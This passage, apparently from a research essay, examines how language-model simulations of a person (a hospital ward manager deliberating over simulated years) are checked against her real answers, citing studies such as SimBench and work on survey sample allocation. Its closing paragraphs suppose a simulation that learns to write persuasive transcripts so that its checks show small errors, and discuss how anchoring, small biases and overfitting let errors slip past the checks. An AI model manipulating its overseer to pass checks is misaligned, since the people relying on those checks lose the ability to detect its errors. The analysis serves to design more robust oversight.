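Groups are probably easier to correct than individuals. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024), a review, found assimilation in simulated societies too immature for general guidelines, but conjectured that filters work best when only totals are observable. In *CityReal* (2026), one language model looks for gaps between a simulated city's statistics and real ones, and another rewrites the instructions of the simulated residents responsible. The program does this for a subset of residents and copies the changes to others with similar personas. But a simulation can match the totals and still get individuals wrong. *Answering the persona, not the person* concludes that its results don't support using synthetic respondents as individual digital twins.

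The strongest evidence that individuals can be simulated comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. Its participants gave the same survey answers two weeks later 79.5% of the time, and simulations built from their interviews and earlier survey answers matched their answers 72.8% of the time. On such questions, using a simulation is nearly as good as asking the person again. But the simulations were no better than a demographic profile alone at predicting what the same people would do in games played for money.

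### Where the checks should go

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between opinions and choices on a larger scale, comparing 45 language models with human answers from 20 datasets. A score of 100 means that a model predicted exactly how people's answers divided among the options, and 0 means that it did only as well as giving every option the same probability. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 40.8, but it scored 67 on American opinion polls, 5.5 on choices between gambles and −38 on one set of moral dilemmas. It dates from early 2025, and newer models may score higher.

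How far the models' scores fell also depended on which group they simulated. On questions where groups of people differ most, scores fell by 9.9 points for people with a given level of religious practice, but by only 1.2 points for men or women.

A manager's deliberation about a ward ends in a decision, so checks spaced according to how well the simulation predicts her opinions will probably be too infrequent.

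Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys*, worked out how to divide a fixed number of human answers among questions. If the questions are equally important and cost the same to ask, each should get answers in proportion to the square root of the variance that remains after the best use of the model. A question with four times the remaining variance gets twice as many answers. In their two datasets, this allocation cut the mean squared error by 11.4% and 10.5%, mostly because the human answers were better distributed among the questions. For 26 of 68 questions in one dataset and 40 of 133 in the other, the best weight to give the model was zero.

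They predicted which questions would be hard from their wording and from past surveys. Someone running a long deliberation could use its earlier checks in the same way, for example by asking the manager about staffing more often if the simulation had often been wrong about it. But the square-root rule assumes the questions are separate, and in a rollout a mistake about staffing soon affects everything else.

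The choice of model may also reduce the need for checks. *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) argues that much of the reported failure comes from asking models trained as assistants to play a role. Kang instead uses base models, which have learned only to continue human text, and gives each one a life story to continue. In SimBench (Hu et al.), assistant training improved predictions where people mostly agree and worsened them where people are most divided, which partly supports Kang's argument. But the best base model scored only 15.9. SimBench gave the base models a description of a group rather than life stories, so its results don't settle Kang's claim.

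### What the checks could miss

Reading the transcript may influence the manager's answer. Suppose it pulls her halfway from her own view toward the simulated one, so that an error of four points produces an innovation of only two. With a gain of 0.78, each check then removes 39% of the error, and eight days of growth multiply the rest by 2.14. The error therefore grows by 31% from one check to the next, even though the checks are on time. Checks at this interval can hold the error down only if the transcript pulls her less than about a third of the way. The innovations would also be too small, so anyone who used them to estimate the growth rate would underestimate it and space the checks further apart.

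An experiment could measure how far transcripts pull readers toward their positions. Two groups of people with similar views would read transcripts that lean opposite ways, one group's at 2 on the scale and the other's at 6. If the groups then answer 3.4 and 4.6 on average, the transcripts have moved them 30% of the way toward those positions. Some of that movement may be legitimate, since a good argument in the transcript might have persuaded the manager if she had thought of it herself. The experiment can't separate good arguments from fluent ones, but it would show whether the checks are independent enough to work.

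A run can also go wrong while she accepts every step, partly because a small bias is hard to detect statistically. If her answers average 0.2 points above or below the simulated ones, no single check will show it, because individual differences in the eight-day cycle are typically about 2.1 points. Reducing the uncertainty of the average to 0.1 points takes about 460 checks, or ten simulated years.

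The other part comes from the question. When she reads 40 days of transcript and writes day 41, she takes the first 40 days as given. She may agree that the next step follows and never consider that she would have gone another way on day two. GPT-4.1 had the same weakness as a reference for measuring persona drift. Some checks should start further back. The real manager could think about the ward for a month without seeing the transcript, and someone could then compare her record with the simulation's for the same month. This would measure accumulated error, but only over periods as long as a person will deliberate.

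Some conclusions may be too hard for any person to check directly. People may still be able to check the reasoning if it divides into small steps, just as they can verify proofs they could never have found. HCH depends on this being possible. A change in what the manager cares about may not divide into such steps, and after 50 simulated years she might have no idea what she would think next. Her answers would then be close to random, with a variance of about 4 on a seven-point scale. A program that still used an R of 1 would keep correcting the simulation toward these random answers, while one that detected the randomness would let the simulation run uncorrected. It would be safer to ask her some questions twice throughout the run and stop when her two answers agree no better than chance.

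Finally, a program that adjusts the simulation to reduce its innovations may do so without making it more like her. Some of this is ordinary overfitting. If five candidate personas only guess at eight yes-or-no choices, the best of them gets 5.6 right on average, or 70%. The longer record in the traffic study guarded against this. A better defence is to withhold some of the manager's answers from every correction and use them only for scoring. If one check in five is for scoring and the corrections still come every eight days, the century-long simulation needs about 5,700 checks, or 15.6 years.

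Withholding some of the real person's answers from the program wouldn't reveal whether the simulation had learned to persuade her. Transcripts that win her agreement produce small innovations (differences between the predicted and actual answers), so the program would favour personas that write them. She reads the same transcript before a withheld check as before any other, so her withheld answers would be influenced too. Only people who hadn't read the transcript could reveal the persuasion, but they couldn't say what comes next in a deliberation they know nothing about.
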